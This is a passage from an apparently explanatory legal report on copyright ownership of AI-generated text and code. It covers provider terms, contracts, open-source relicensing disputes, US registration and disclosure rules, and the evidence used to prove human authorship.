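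If the author had given the model detailed, recorded directions for the 3,000 words, the author would probably win in Beijing, but would win in Munich only if the creative content of the directions dominated the result. On the Copyright Office's view, the author would still have no claim in New York to the sentences the model composed. In London, the directions might make the author an ordinary human author, whose copyright would last much longer. If they did not, the author could still rely on section 9(3).

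National treatment can give authors more rights abroad than at home. An American with no copyright in the 3,000 words in New York could still sue over them in London. Countries may normally limit a foreign work's protection to the term its home country gives, and the UK generally does, but the 1988 Act exempts computer-generated works from that limit and protects them for fifty years. A British author has no such advantage in New York. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), an American appeals court used Russian law to decide who owned articles from Russian newspapers, but American law to decide infringement. A British author could cite that case to show who owns a copyright, but only if American law recognised a copyright in the text.

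Ukraine's special right probably has no force in other countries. The Berne Convention covers literary and artistic works, and Ukraine's law describes the objects this right protects as non-original, so other countries have no evident duty to recognise it.

A rival in New York who puts the 3,000 words on a website for British customers may infringe a British copyright while acting lawfully under American law. The author could sue in London over the British use, but could not use section 9(3) to have the text removed for American readers. A rival who wants to sell the same edition everywhere has to leave out any text protected in one of its markets, or pay for a licence there.

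## What contracts and software licences can and cannot settle

A contract can decide which party gets any copyright in a passage, and which party bears the loss if there turns out to be none. If the passage has no copyright in New York, a contract cannot give the author or anyone else a right against someone outside the contract who copies it there.

### What the providers hand over

Before generating any text, the handbook's writer made one contract by accepting the terms of the company that runs the model. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", and the company assigns to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain nearly the same assignment, but only "subject to your compliance" with the rest of the terms. Google (2026) assigns nothing in its general terms of service, but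 promises that it "won't claim ownership" of original content that users generate.

The words "if any" make the assignment work like a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest a person has in a piece of land without promising that they have one. If OpenAI has no copyright in a chapter, the user receives none, and OpenAI has broken no promise. In the United States that is the normal result. If a British court decided that the provider owned a copyright under section 9(3), OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover British users, would transfer it to the user. A Google user would have only Google's promise not to claim the text, and could not use that promise to sue someone who copied it. If an Anthropic user had broken the terms, the assignment might never have taken effect.

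OpenAI also warns that output "may not be unique" and excludes other users' output from the assignment. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to developers, reserve the right to generate "the same or similar content for others". Users who enter the same prompt get the same odds for each word, so two people who ask for a sentence about keeping receipts may well receive the same one, though long passages rarely match. Neither could sue the other even if both had a copyright, because infringement requires copying.

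All three companies also refuse to guarantee that the output is free of other people's copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic limit what they would owe a consumer to $100 or that person's recent fees, whichever is greater. Business customers sign separate terms, which may protect them better.

### Using a contract to stop copying

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) shows how far a contract can replace a missing copyright. ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM. After *Feist* it could not rely on copyright in the listings, so it sold the discs with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online. An appeals court enforced the licence against him because he had accepted it, but noted that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

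The handbook's author could similarly sell downloads on terms that forbid reprinting the 3,000 generated words. Those terms would bind the buyer, but not a rival who borrowed the buyer's copy and reprinted the words from it.

Even the claim against the buyer is uncertain in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate it. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 an appeals court in New York held that copyright law barred its contract claim.

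### Keeping a text secret

Trade secrecy protects information whether a person or a model wrote it. The information must gain value from not being generally known, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) says that it doesn't have to be new or creative. A pricing manual that a model generated for a company's own staff can therefore be a trade secret. The handbook cannot be a trade secret once it is published, but its unpublished drafts can, and a confidentiality agreement can stop an editor from passing them on.

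Lawyers Jahner interviewed warn that typing a secret into a public chatbot probably destroys its protection as a trade secret. They advise using only models that run on the company's own servers. This seems too strict as a general rule, since companies routinely keep secrets in email accounts and online storage run by other firms. The terms of the service should matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, so a writer who never changed that setting has a weaker claim to secrecy than a company whose contract forbids such use. A rival may also obtain the secret without stealing it. One of the lawyers pointed out that an expert witness could ask a chatbot for similar code and get something nearly identical.

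A company may still need copyright. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally posted 500,000 lines of internal code for Claude on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent copyright takedown notices to contain the leak. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued that Anthropic had undercut its notices by advertising how much of its code its AI had written. He told Jahner that such boasts have since become less common.

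### Employees

*Thaler* read the rule on works made for hire to mean that an American employer takes over the authorship of a human employee. If the employee has a model generate a report, there is no authorship to take over. A clause giving the company ownership of all work product still prevents the employee from claiming the report, but it doesn't prevent a competitor from copying it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) describes employees in all kinds of businesses, including those outside the technology industry, who build useful software by describing it to a model, a practice called "vibe coding". Some may use personal accounts, in which case the provider assigns any rights it has in the output to the employee, and the employer receives those rights only if the employment contract passes them on.

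A better employment clause relies less on copyright. It requires staff to use approved accounts, record which parts a model generated and keep the material confidential whether or not anyone owns it. It also assigns to the employer any rights that exist in any country. An employee who leaves for a competitor must still keep the material confidential. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies already document what their engineers contribute and keep people involved in their most valuable projects.

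### Freelancers

A client who pays a freelancer does not automatically own the copyright. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a sculptor commissioned by the Community for Creative Non-Violence was an independent contractor, so the sculpture was not a work made for hire. A commissioned work counts as made for hire only if it belongs to one of nine categories in the Copyright Act and both sides agree in writing that it is made for hire. One category is "instructional text", which might cover the handbook if its purpose is systematic teaching. To be safe, clients usually ask for an assignment of the copyright as well.

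A typical assignment transfers "all copyright in the Work". This is valid for a mixed text, but it transfers nothing for the generated passages. The client may never notice, because the wording is the same whether a person wrote all of the text or none of it.

The warranties cause more trouble, because freelancers often promise that they are the sole author, that the text is original and that it does not infringe anyone's rights.

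- **Sole authorship.** This promise is false for a passage that has no author. Passing off generated text as human writing also breaks OpenAI's and Google's terms.
- **Originality.** The freelancer can argue that "original" only means not copied from anyone. The client can answer that it means original enough to have copyright.
- **Non-infringement.** The freelancer takes on a risk that the provider refused. If the model reproduced a paragraph from a textbook, the freelancer may owe the client for the entire loss and recover almost nothing from the provider.

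A better contract lists the passages the model generated. The freelancer gives the full warranties for everything else. For the generated passages, they promise only what they can do, such as checking for copied text and not selling the same passages to another client. The assignment should cover the prompts, notes and earlier drafts as well as the finished text.

### Publishers

Authors usually keep their copyright and give the publisher an exclusive licence. That licence cannot stop others from publishing a passage that is in the public domain. Publishers sell plenty of editions of Jane Austen knowing that competitors can too, but a publisher who pays for a new book expects to be the only one selling it.

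A publisher's standard contract often puts the risk of uncertain ownership on the author, who typically warrants that they own the copyright in the entire work and agrees to cover the publisher's losses if they don't. If a language model wrote part of the text, the author may be in breach as soon as they sign, even if nobody ever copies the book. If the publisher then sells translation rights with the same warranty, it becomes liable to the foreign publisher too.

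A better contract allows spelling and grammar tools, requires the publisher's consent for generated passages, and lets the publisher either accept those passages at a lower price or ask the author to rewrite them. Only rewriting helps the publisher against a rival who copies the text, because it gives the author a copyright in the changes, which the author can then license to the publisher.

### A client who paid for the handbook

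Suppose a client paid a freelancer $10,000 to write the handbook. The table compares what the client gets in the United States from an ordinary contract, which assigns all copyright in "the Work" and warrants that it is original, and from a better contract of the kind described above.

| Part of the handbook | Ordinary contract | Better contract |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 typed words | The copyright | The copyright |
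| 3,000 generated words, unchanged | The text without copyright, and perhaps a claim for breach of warranty | The text without copyright, but clearly marked, and a promise not to resell it |
| 2,000 generated words, heavily rewritten | The copyright in the changes | The copyright in the changes, and the model's first version for comparison |
| 1,000 typed words, rephrased by the model | The copyright in what survives of the draft | The copyright in the whole draft |

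The last row is easy to overlook. If "the Work" means only the finished handbook, the freelancer may still own the original draft and could sell it to someone else, at least where the model changed most of the wording.

Neither contract lets the client stop a rival from reprinting the 3,000 generated words. Under the ordinary contract, the client can try to recover money from the freelancer. At a dollar a word, those passages cost $3,000, but a court might award much less because the client can still use and sell them. Under the better contract, the client would have known before publication which passages a rival could take, and could have paid the freelancer to rewrite the most valuable chapter while leaving a routine page about receipts as it was.

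### How much code models write

Source code is the largest case, because copyright law treats programs as literary works and models now write much of the new code. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects figures that technology companies have given for their own code. Microsoft's chief executive said in early 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80 per cent.

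These numbers don't measure how much code lacks copyright. Microsoft's figure covers stored code and Google's covers new code, and neither shows how much engineers rewrote afterwards. An October 2025 survey cited by Bloomberg Government is even less precise, because its figure of 42 per cent of code is the developers' own estimate and includes code that was merely AI-assisted.

### Why open-source conditions need copyright

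Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code under the same licence. The LGPL, a milder copyleft licence, applies this requirement to changes in a shared component but not to every program that uses the component.

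These conditions depend on copyright, because copying code without permission is normally infringement. The licence gives permission only to people who follow its conditions, so the owner can sue anyone who copies the code and ignores them. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways.

If a program has no copyright, anyone can copy it without permission and ignore the licence conditions. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) therefore concludes that nobody can attach licence terms, including copyleft, to such code. The developer could try to enforce the licence as a contract, but a company that received the code from somebody else might never have agreed to it.

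Most programs mix human-written and generated code, though, and the licence still covers the human-written code when a few functions are generated. Anyone could extract those functions and use them freely, but not the whole program. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* says that changes a model makes to a copyleft program must carry the program's licence. This is convincing when someone distributes the changed program, because it still contains the human-written code, but less convincing for a new, self-contained function that someone could extract and use elsewhere.

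In *Artificial Code*, Asay finds it ironic that open-source code gave AI developers a vast, low-risk supply of training material for models that now threaten the legal basis of open source. Tushnet's symposium notes, *Panel 5* (2026), record the worry that companies will publish less code and rely more on trade secrecy.

### The chardet rewrite

Developers can also use a model to replace licensed code. The best-documented dispute concerns chardet, a small component that works out which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it for more than a decade. Blanchard wanted it to become part of Python's standard library, but the licence was an obstacle. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He had completely rewritten the code with Claude, but the new version kept the old name and worked as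 a direct replacement.

Pilgrim objected within days that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Corbet (2026) quotes both men in *The relicensing of chardet*. Pilgrim argued that this was not a clean-room rewrite because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code. In a clean-room rewrite, one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen the code, writes a new one from the description. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means to an end. He said he had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and reviewed every part of the result. Meeker reports in *The Chardet Controversy* that a comparison tool measured less than 1.3 per cent structural similarity between the new version and any earlier one.

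Blanchard is right that the law does not require a clean room. Pilgrim's point about exposure shows only that Blanchard could have copied the old code. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL. Fontana saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected expression from the old versions in it. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks this is probably correct.

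The low similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks. As Corbet points out, translating chardet into another programming language would also produce a low score, but most people would call the translation a derived work. Claude also read some of the old source code and had almost certainly trained on earlier versions. To win, Pilgrim would still have to show that particular creative choices survived, much as someone who wrote a detailed story outline would have to show that a rival had copied its scenes.

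Whether the new version has its own copyright is a separate question, because a program can infringe an old copyright without having a new one. Blanchard said he had not written the code by hand, so on the U.S. Copyright Office's view he may own little beyond creative choices about its structure. Meeker reports that he later switched to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't even require a notice, to avoid the question. He gave up almost nothing by switching because he had wanted few conditions in the first place, but a project that depended on copyleft could not solve its problem that way.

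The uncertainty affects people in practice before any court rules. A volunteer who packages chardet for Fedora, a version of Linux, said on Fedora's legal mailing list (2026) that he could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while but expected more such cases. Willison notes that coding agents can now do in hours a kind of rewrite that used to take teams of engineers weeks or months.

Closed programs can also be imitated. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs in which the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe applications. The project describes them as clean-room versions built from public specifications and watching how Adobe's software works. It is still unclear how much of the code Claude generated. Adobe doesn't publish the code of its current programs, so Thomas would have had far less opportunity to copy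 it than Blanchard had with chardet. Copying what a program does is generally lawful, because copyright does not protect functionality.

### How much of a program can still have an owner

Guadamuz doubts that most new software is in the public domain. In his October article, he suggests that existing law may already be able to protect it. He also suggests that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright comes mainly from a few American disputes. Outside the United States, *Li v. Liu* and section 9(3) support his view. Even under the U.S. Copyright Office's rules, much of this code could be partly protected, because few professional programmers accept whatever a model returns.

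In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee (2026) argues that under the Copyright Office's approach, copyright protection is shrinking as people leave more of the writing to models. He thinks American courts should accept programmers as authors if they creatively select and arrange the parts of a program, for example by structuring its modules or designing its screens. But he concedes that this copyright would be thin, meaning it would stop only nearly identical copies.

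In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026), Mark Lemley of Stanford calls AI-generated code "uncopyrightable regardless of how it is made" and gives three possibilities. If the model copies someone's proprietary code, the user loses protection even for original parts mixed up with it. If it copies open-source code, the user has agreed, even if unwittingly, to let others copy the result. If it writes new code, that code has no author.

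The first two possibilities apply only to programs that contain copied code, and Lemley would need to show that most do. It is also doubtful that people can agree to a licence they don't know about. An owner could sue them for infringement, but that is different from forcing them to publish their own code. The third possibility is the strongest, but it covers the lines the model wrote and may not cover a person's changes or the program's overall design.

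Guadamuz and Lee disagree less than they appear to. A program can have enough human-authored structure for copyright to protect it as a whole, even if anyone may copy most of its individual functions. That may be enough for a company that sells software, since its main worry is often that someone will distribute the complete program. It is much less useful to a copyleft project, because others can take its code in pieces or have a model rewrite it.

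Thin protection also requires that a person designed the structure. The FSFE advises developers to structure their programs themselves and use models only to help carry out their ideas. This is harder when coding agents plan entire programs. Someone who types "build me a bookkeeping app" and publishes the result unchanged hasn't chosen the modules or the code inside them. In the Copyright Office's view, a competitor in New York could copy the entire program.

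## Registering a mixed text in the United States

Registration, like a contract, cannot create copyright in the generated parts of a text, and the human parts have copyright without it. Writers register because it helps them enforce their rights. The owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering. *Copyright Registration for Works Containing AI-Generated Material* (Englund, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) adds that registration can entitle the owner to statutory damages, legal fees and a presumption that the copyright is valid. The presumption applies if the owner registers within five years of publication.

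Statutory damages matter most for a text that earns little. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the owner lost. To qualify for these damages or recover legal fees, the owner must normally have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Suppose a rival sells fifty copies of the handbook at $10 each. An author who registered too late might prove a loss of a few hundred dollars and spend far more on a lawyer.

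Small claims can also go to the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the Copyright Office, if the owner has at least applied to register. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026) reports that the Board has received more than 2,000 claims, but that about 30 per cent of the people accused opt out, which leaves the claimant with the ordinary courts. Registration has also determined which authors could share in a settlement over AI training.

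### What an applicant has to disclose

The Copyright Office set out its rules for AI-generated material in March 2023 and explained them in a webinar that June. The rules still apply, and the Office's 2025 report on AI output is "broadly consistent" with them, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material*. Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that more guidance on disclaimers would follow later that year, but it had not appeared by early December.

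Applicants must disclose AI-generated material unless it is de minimis, meaning too small to matter legally. Robert Kasunic, the U.S. Copyright Office's director of registration policy, gave a test for this in a webinar (transcript in *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, 2023). Applicants must disclose the material if it would have been creative enough for copyright had a person created it. Kasunic and his deputy, Erik Bertin, applied the test to hypothetical books.

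| Book | What the AI did | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| A novel for young adults | Suggested names, plot points and dialogue, none of which the author put in the book | Disclose nothing |
| A children's textbook | Checked spelling and grammar, numbered the pages and made a table of contents | Disclose nothing about the AI |
| A children's book in rhyme | Supplied two rhyming lines on six or seven occasions | Exclude those lines |
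| A novel in letters and emails | Generated one correspondent's messages, some of which the author revised | Claim the revisions and exclude the unrevised text |
| A memoir in Japanese | Translated the book into English | Register the Japanese original |

Because *Feist* requires so little creativity, even a plain generated paragraph about invoices needs a disclaimer. Englund and colleagues, writing before the webinar, cited an older rule under which applicants exclude only material that forms an appreciable portion of the work as a whole. Under that rule, one generated paragraph in a 10,000-word book might not count. Kasunic left some room for this by adding that a "trivial amount" is also de minimis, but when an audience member asked for an exact threshold, he said there was no numeric rule. Disclosing a doubtful paragraph is the safer choice because it takes the applicant almost no effort.

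### Filling in the form

The U.S. Copyright Office requires the Standard Application for a text with AI-generated material, because its other forms have no field for excluding that material. The Office's *Fees* lists the Standard Application at $65 and the simpler form open to a single author at $45. Both fees will rise on 5 January 2027, according to the Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026).

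In the author field, the applicant names the human author, or the employer if the text is a work made for hire. Neither the model nor the company that provides it belongs in this field, even as a co-author. The applicant then describes what the human created and, on a later screen, enters what the claim excludes and what it includes. If the applicant fills in only one of those last two fields, the online system returns an error.

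A short, general description is enough for each field. Bertin said the Office does not want a spreadsheet showing where the AI material appears, and the applicant should submit the complete text with the generated passages still in it. An applicant who doesn't know what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material. An examiner will then contact the applicant, which may delay registration.

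For the handbook, the entries could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | The person's name |
| Author Created | Text; revisions to AI-generated text |
| Material Excluded | Some text generated by artificial intelligence |
| New Material Included | Text; revisions to AI-generated text |
| Note to Copyright Office | An AI system rephrased some passages that the author had written. The author claims the original expression that remains in them. |

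If the person arranged the passages creatively, the second and fourth entries should also mention the selection and arrangement of human and AI-generated text.

The first 7,000 words are easy to deal with. The person claims the 4,000 words they typed as text and excludes the model's 3,000 unchanged words.

### The rewritten and rephrased words

The 2,000 rewritten words resemble the novel in letters, whose author should claim "revisions and modifications to AI generated text". The person would gain nothing by leaving the model out of the description, even though little of its wording survived in the rewritten part, because the application needs a disclaimer for the 3,000 unchanged words anyway. The omission would be accurate if only short phrases survived, but it would still leave the person open to an accusation of hiding something.

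An applicant who excludes all 2,000 words for safety makes the opposite mistake, because the registration then doesn't cover changes that do have copyright. Englund and colleagues warn applicants to word the exclusion carefully so that they don't give up a good claim. The word "some" in the handbook's entry matters because "text generated by artificial intelligence" could describe every passage that began with a model, while "some text" leaves room for the person's rewriting. Neither wording shows which sentences belong to whom. Kasunic said these statements only put courts and the public on notice, and that courts decide what a copier took.

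The webinar has no example like the 1,000 rephrased words. The closest is the Japanese memoir, which is discouraging. Bertin said that a machine translation "does not contain any human authorship" and that the Office would probably refuse to register it. That is hard to reconcile with the Office's 2025 report, in which the Office accepts claims to expressive input such as the drawing behind *Rose Enigma*. Unlike a translation, a page rephrased by a model in the same language may also keep whole sentences of the draft. The later report is the better guide here, and the note in the last row of the table is based on it.

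The person could instead register the draft before giving it to the model, which Kasunic said would provide "the cleanest claim". For the handbook, this could mean registering all 5,000 words the person typed before combining them with anything generated. The person could probably use the $45 form without a disclaimer. A second application, excluding the text already registered, would then have to cover the creative changes to the 2,000 rewritten words.

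Kasunic argued that anyone who copies a machine translation also infringes the original, so the author can sue on the original's registration. This argument works for a faithful translation, which follows its source sentence by sentence, but less well if a model replaced most of the wording in a person's draft. The author could still sue on the draft's registration, but someone who copied the model's version might have taken nothing from the draft.

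Some writers will believe they also own the 3,000 unchanged words because they gave the model detailed directions. They can say so in the note to the Office, but the Office will probably refuse registration unless a court disagrees with it about prompts. Jason Allen did this and has no registration at all. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says he "likely could have successfully registered" his picture if he had disclaimed what Midjourney generated. For most writers, disclaiming is the better choice. It limits the registration and not the copyright itself, so a writer could in principle apply again if the law changed, although a defendant would quote the earlier disclaimer.

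### Zarya of the Dawn

The Office developed these rules after it had to reopen a registration. *Zarya of the Dawn* is an 18-page comic book by Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the text and used Midjourney for the pictures. The Office registered it on 15 September 2022 (Cooley, *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel*, 2023). The application did not disclose the use of AI, and the Office assumed that a person had created the whole book.

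Kashtanova then announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork. The Office read this, said it would cancel the registration, and invited Kashtanova to explain why it should not. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* describes two arguments in the reply. The main one was that Midjourney was only a tool. According to Internet and Technology Law, Kashtanova compared it to a photographer's camera and to Photoshop. Kashtanova also described writing hundreds or thousands of prompts to get the pictures right. The fallback was that the book was a protected compilation because Kashtanova had chosen and arranged its text and pictures.

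The Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second. In a letter of 21 February 2023, it concluded that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and pictures, but that the individual pictures had no human author. It cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* quotes the new registration as covering the text and the arrangement of that text with "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". The March guidance followed about three weeks later.

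Kashtanova lost protection for the pictures but kept a valid registration for everything else, and could still sue someone who reprinted the book. After a similar omission, the handbook's author could expect to lose protection for the 3,000 unchanged words and keep it for the rest. The Office would find it harder to separate the two, though, because it would depend on the author's account of which paragraphs were generated, while anyone can tell a comic's text from its pictures.

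### Correcting an application

A writer who discovers the omission while the application is pending should contact the Office's Public Information Office. Its staff add a note to the record, and the examiner may then ask what the human contributed.

After registration, the owner can correct the record by filing a supplementary registration that describes the human contribution and excludes the AI-generated material. The Office issues a new certificate but does not delete the old one. Each has its own effective date, and in a lawsuit the court decides which date applies. A rival who copied the handbook between the two dates would argue for the later one, because the author might then have registered too late for statutory damages.

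The Office has been inconsistent about registrations older than the guidance. In March 2023, it told people who had already applied to check their applications and correct them if necessary. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) therefore treats the requirement as retroactive. But Kasunic said in the webinar that the Office was not requiring disclosure for works submitted before 16 March 2023, that it was generally not reopening old registrations, and that correcting one was the owner's decision. An owner about to sue has the most reason to correct a registration, since the defendant's lawyers will look for mistakes.

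### When the application is wrong

The Office generally accepts what applicants write unless it is implausible or conflicts with something the Office or the public already knows, so a chapter written by AI can easily be registered if the applicant doesn't disclose it. If the Office learns of the chapter later, it may cancel the registration, or add an annotation if the work mixes human and AI-generated material. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

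A defendant can attack the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act. An inaccurate registration still lets its owner sue unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Register would likely have refused the application had the Office known the truth.

The Supreme Court interpreted the first condition in *Unicolors v. H&M*. Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in one application, which is allowed only for works published together, but it had not released all of them to the general public at the same time. Fross Zelnick's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P* explains that the appeals court refused to excuse the error because Unicolors had known the facts and had only misunderstood the law. On 24 February 2022 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L. P* (2022) that an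 honest mistake of fact or law can excuse an inaccuracy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Holds Inaccuracy in a Copyright Registration Only Invalidates the Registration* (2022) notes that, for the registration to be invalidated, the applicant must have actually known of the error or been wilfully blind to it, and calls the result forgiving to creators who are not lawyers.

A novelist who has never heard of the disclosure rule and does not mention three generated pages should therefore keep the registration. A publisher's lawyer who files dozens of applications a year would struggle to use the same excuse, because the Supreme Court allowed judges to infer knowledge from an applicant's experience and the rule's complexity. A writer who knows the rule but thinks it legally wrong is in a weaker position than Unicolors was. Such a writer may honestly believe that prompting amounts to authorship,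 but that belief does not explain concealing that a model generated the text.

Proving that an applicant knew of an error in its registration can also require a trial. In *LADS Network Solutions, Inc. v. Agilis Systems, LLC*, as described by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, a judge voided a software company's registration because the code it submitted referred to components that did not exist on the claimed publication date. The appeals court held that this discrepancy did not settle whether the company knew of the error.

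The second condition may protect the handbook even if its author lied. Kasunic said that disclosing AI material "only occasionally results in refusal", and the Office would almost certainly have registered some part of a handbook with 4,000 typed words. A defendant could argue that the Office would have refused this application, which claimed the whole text, as it refused Allen's. The author could cite *Zarya*, where the Office narrowed the claim and kept the work registered. The outcome may depend on whether the author would have accepted a disclaimer if an examiner had asked for one.

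Judges must consult the Register before deciding this second point. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies to such requests between 2009 and April 2026. In a dispute over a builder's twenty-page brochure, the court asked for advice on 8 January 2026 and the reply is dated 23 March, more than ten weeks later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on undisclosed AI-generated text under section 411(b), so it is uncertain how judges will apply *Unicolors* to it.

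A registration that survives this attack still does not protect the generated words. Kasunic said that the presumption of validity does not extend to undisclosed AI-generated material, and that an owner cannot base an infringement claim on that material. A rival who reprinted the whole handbook would have good reason to challenge the registration, but one who took only the 3,000 unchanged words could argue, without challenging the registration, that those words have no author, if there were a way to establish which words they were.

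## Proving which words a person wrote

If a rival reprints a chapter of the handbook and the author sues, someone has to show where its sentences came from. Some evidence comes from the writing process, such as drafts and conversations with the model, and the rest comes from the finished text or its file.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version histories | What the text said on a given date and how it changed | The person may have pasted in or retyped a model's words |
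| Prompt log | What the model received and what it returned | Another model may have written the prompt |
| Keystroke or screen recording | How the words got onto the page | The person may have been copying from another device |
| Statistical detector | Whether the wording resembles a model's | It can misjudge edited text and short passages |
| Watermark | That a particular provider's model probably chose the words | Paraphrasing weakens it, and many texts never had one |
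| Signed metadata | Which program vouched for the file, and whether the file has changed since | Copying the text leaves it behind |

### Drafts, logs and recordings

Online word processors save timestamped versions of a document. Suppose the handbook's version history shows half a chapter at 9:00 and 600 more words at 9:01. Nobody types that fast, so the author must have pasted them in, either from a model or from their own notes. If a prompt log shows the same 600 words as output at 8:58, the model generated them.

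The log is even more useful for text that both the person and the model shaped. For the 2,000 words the person rewrote, it contains the model's first version, so a court can see what the person changed. For the 1,000 words the model rephrased, it contains the prompt with the person's draft. A court needs these earlier versions to make the comparison with the published text that American law requires.

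A keystroke recording stores each key press and its time, and a screen recording shows which windows were open. People who are composing usually pause, delete and jump back, while people who are copying tend to type straight through. These recordings are good evidence against careless cheating, but weaker evidence when someone fakes the writing process carefully, for example by reading a model's answer on a phone and typing it out with a few deliberate pauses, or by using a program that imitates typing.

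Any of these records could also be made up afterwards. People can change the dates on their own files, and a model can turn a finished chapter into a plausible series of "earlier drafts" within minutes. Copies held by somebody else, such as the provider's record of a conversation or a draft emailed to an editor, are harder to fake. An author can compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and send it to a lawyer. If the file still matches the hash later, that proves the file existed when the author sent the hash, but not who wrote it. Chinese courts have asked for records from the time of creation, and one rejected a simulation made afterwards.

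### Who wrote the prompt

Even a genuine prompt log leaves open who wrote the prompt. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, examined a score that other researchers had proposed for measuring the human share of a text. It relies on surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a sequence of words. The score is

1 − (surprisal with the prompt ÷ surprisal without the prompt).

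If a text has a surprisal of 100 when the model doesn't see the prompt and 40 when it does, the score is 0.6, which is meant to be the share of the information that the person supplied. In earlier tests, the score agreed with 96 per cent of people's judgments about which of two texts had more human input.

Amin and colleagues found an easy way to inflate the human-share score. They asked seven models to write news articles from 300 titles and to copy eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", from the prompt into each article. The codes added nothing to the story but raised the average score by 13 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the model. The researchers then rescored the same articles after removing the codes from the prompt shown to the evaluating model. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average human share was 85 per cent with the full prompt and 15 per cent without the codes.

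This happens because the score weights each part of a text by its surprisal, not its importance. Suppose an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, and the codes add another 100 with a score of 0.95. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so a few meaningless strings have raised it by 0.11. Excluding codes would not solve the problem, because names, quotations and technical terms have the same effect.

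Even a better score would not reveal who wrote the prompt. Suppose one person writes a detailed outline and pastes it into a chatbot, while another pastes in an identical outline written by a second model. The two logs look the same. If the first person contributed 80 per cent of the result and the second contributed nothing, any method that uses only the log must give both the same figure, so it will be wrong about one of them by at least 40 percentage points. Amin and colleagues prove this for every such method, including those that use much stronger models. Their proof covers the worst case and does not measure how often people pass off a model's prompt as their own. Still, someone who writes a 2,000-word outline would be wise to keep the notes behind it as well as the conversation.

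### What detectors get right

Statistical detectors need only the finished text. They look for patterns more common in generated writing, and the best are now very accurate on whole documents. In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta faced accusations that a prize-winning story it had published was AI-generated, and asked Claude whether this was true. Critics mocked the magazine for asking, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Granta was only "a few months early".

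Researchers gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the fully generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a specialised commercial detector. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Gemini wrongly attributed the prose of one to AI, while Pangram made no such errors.

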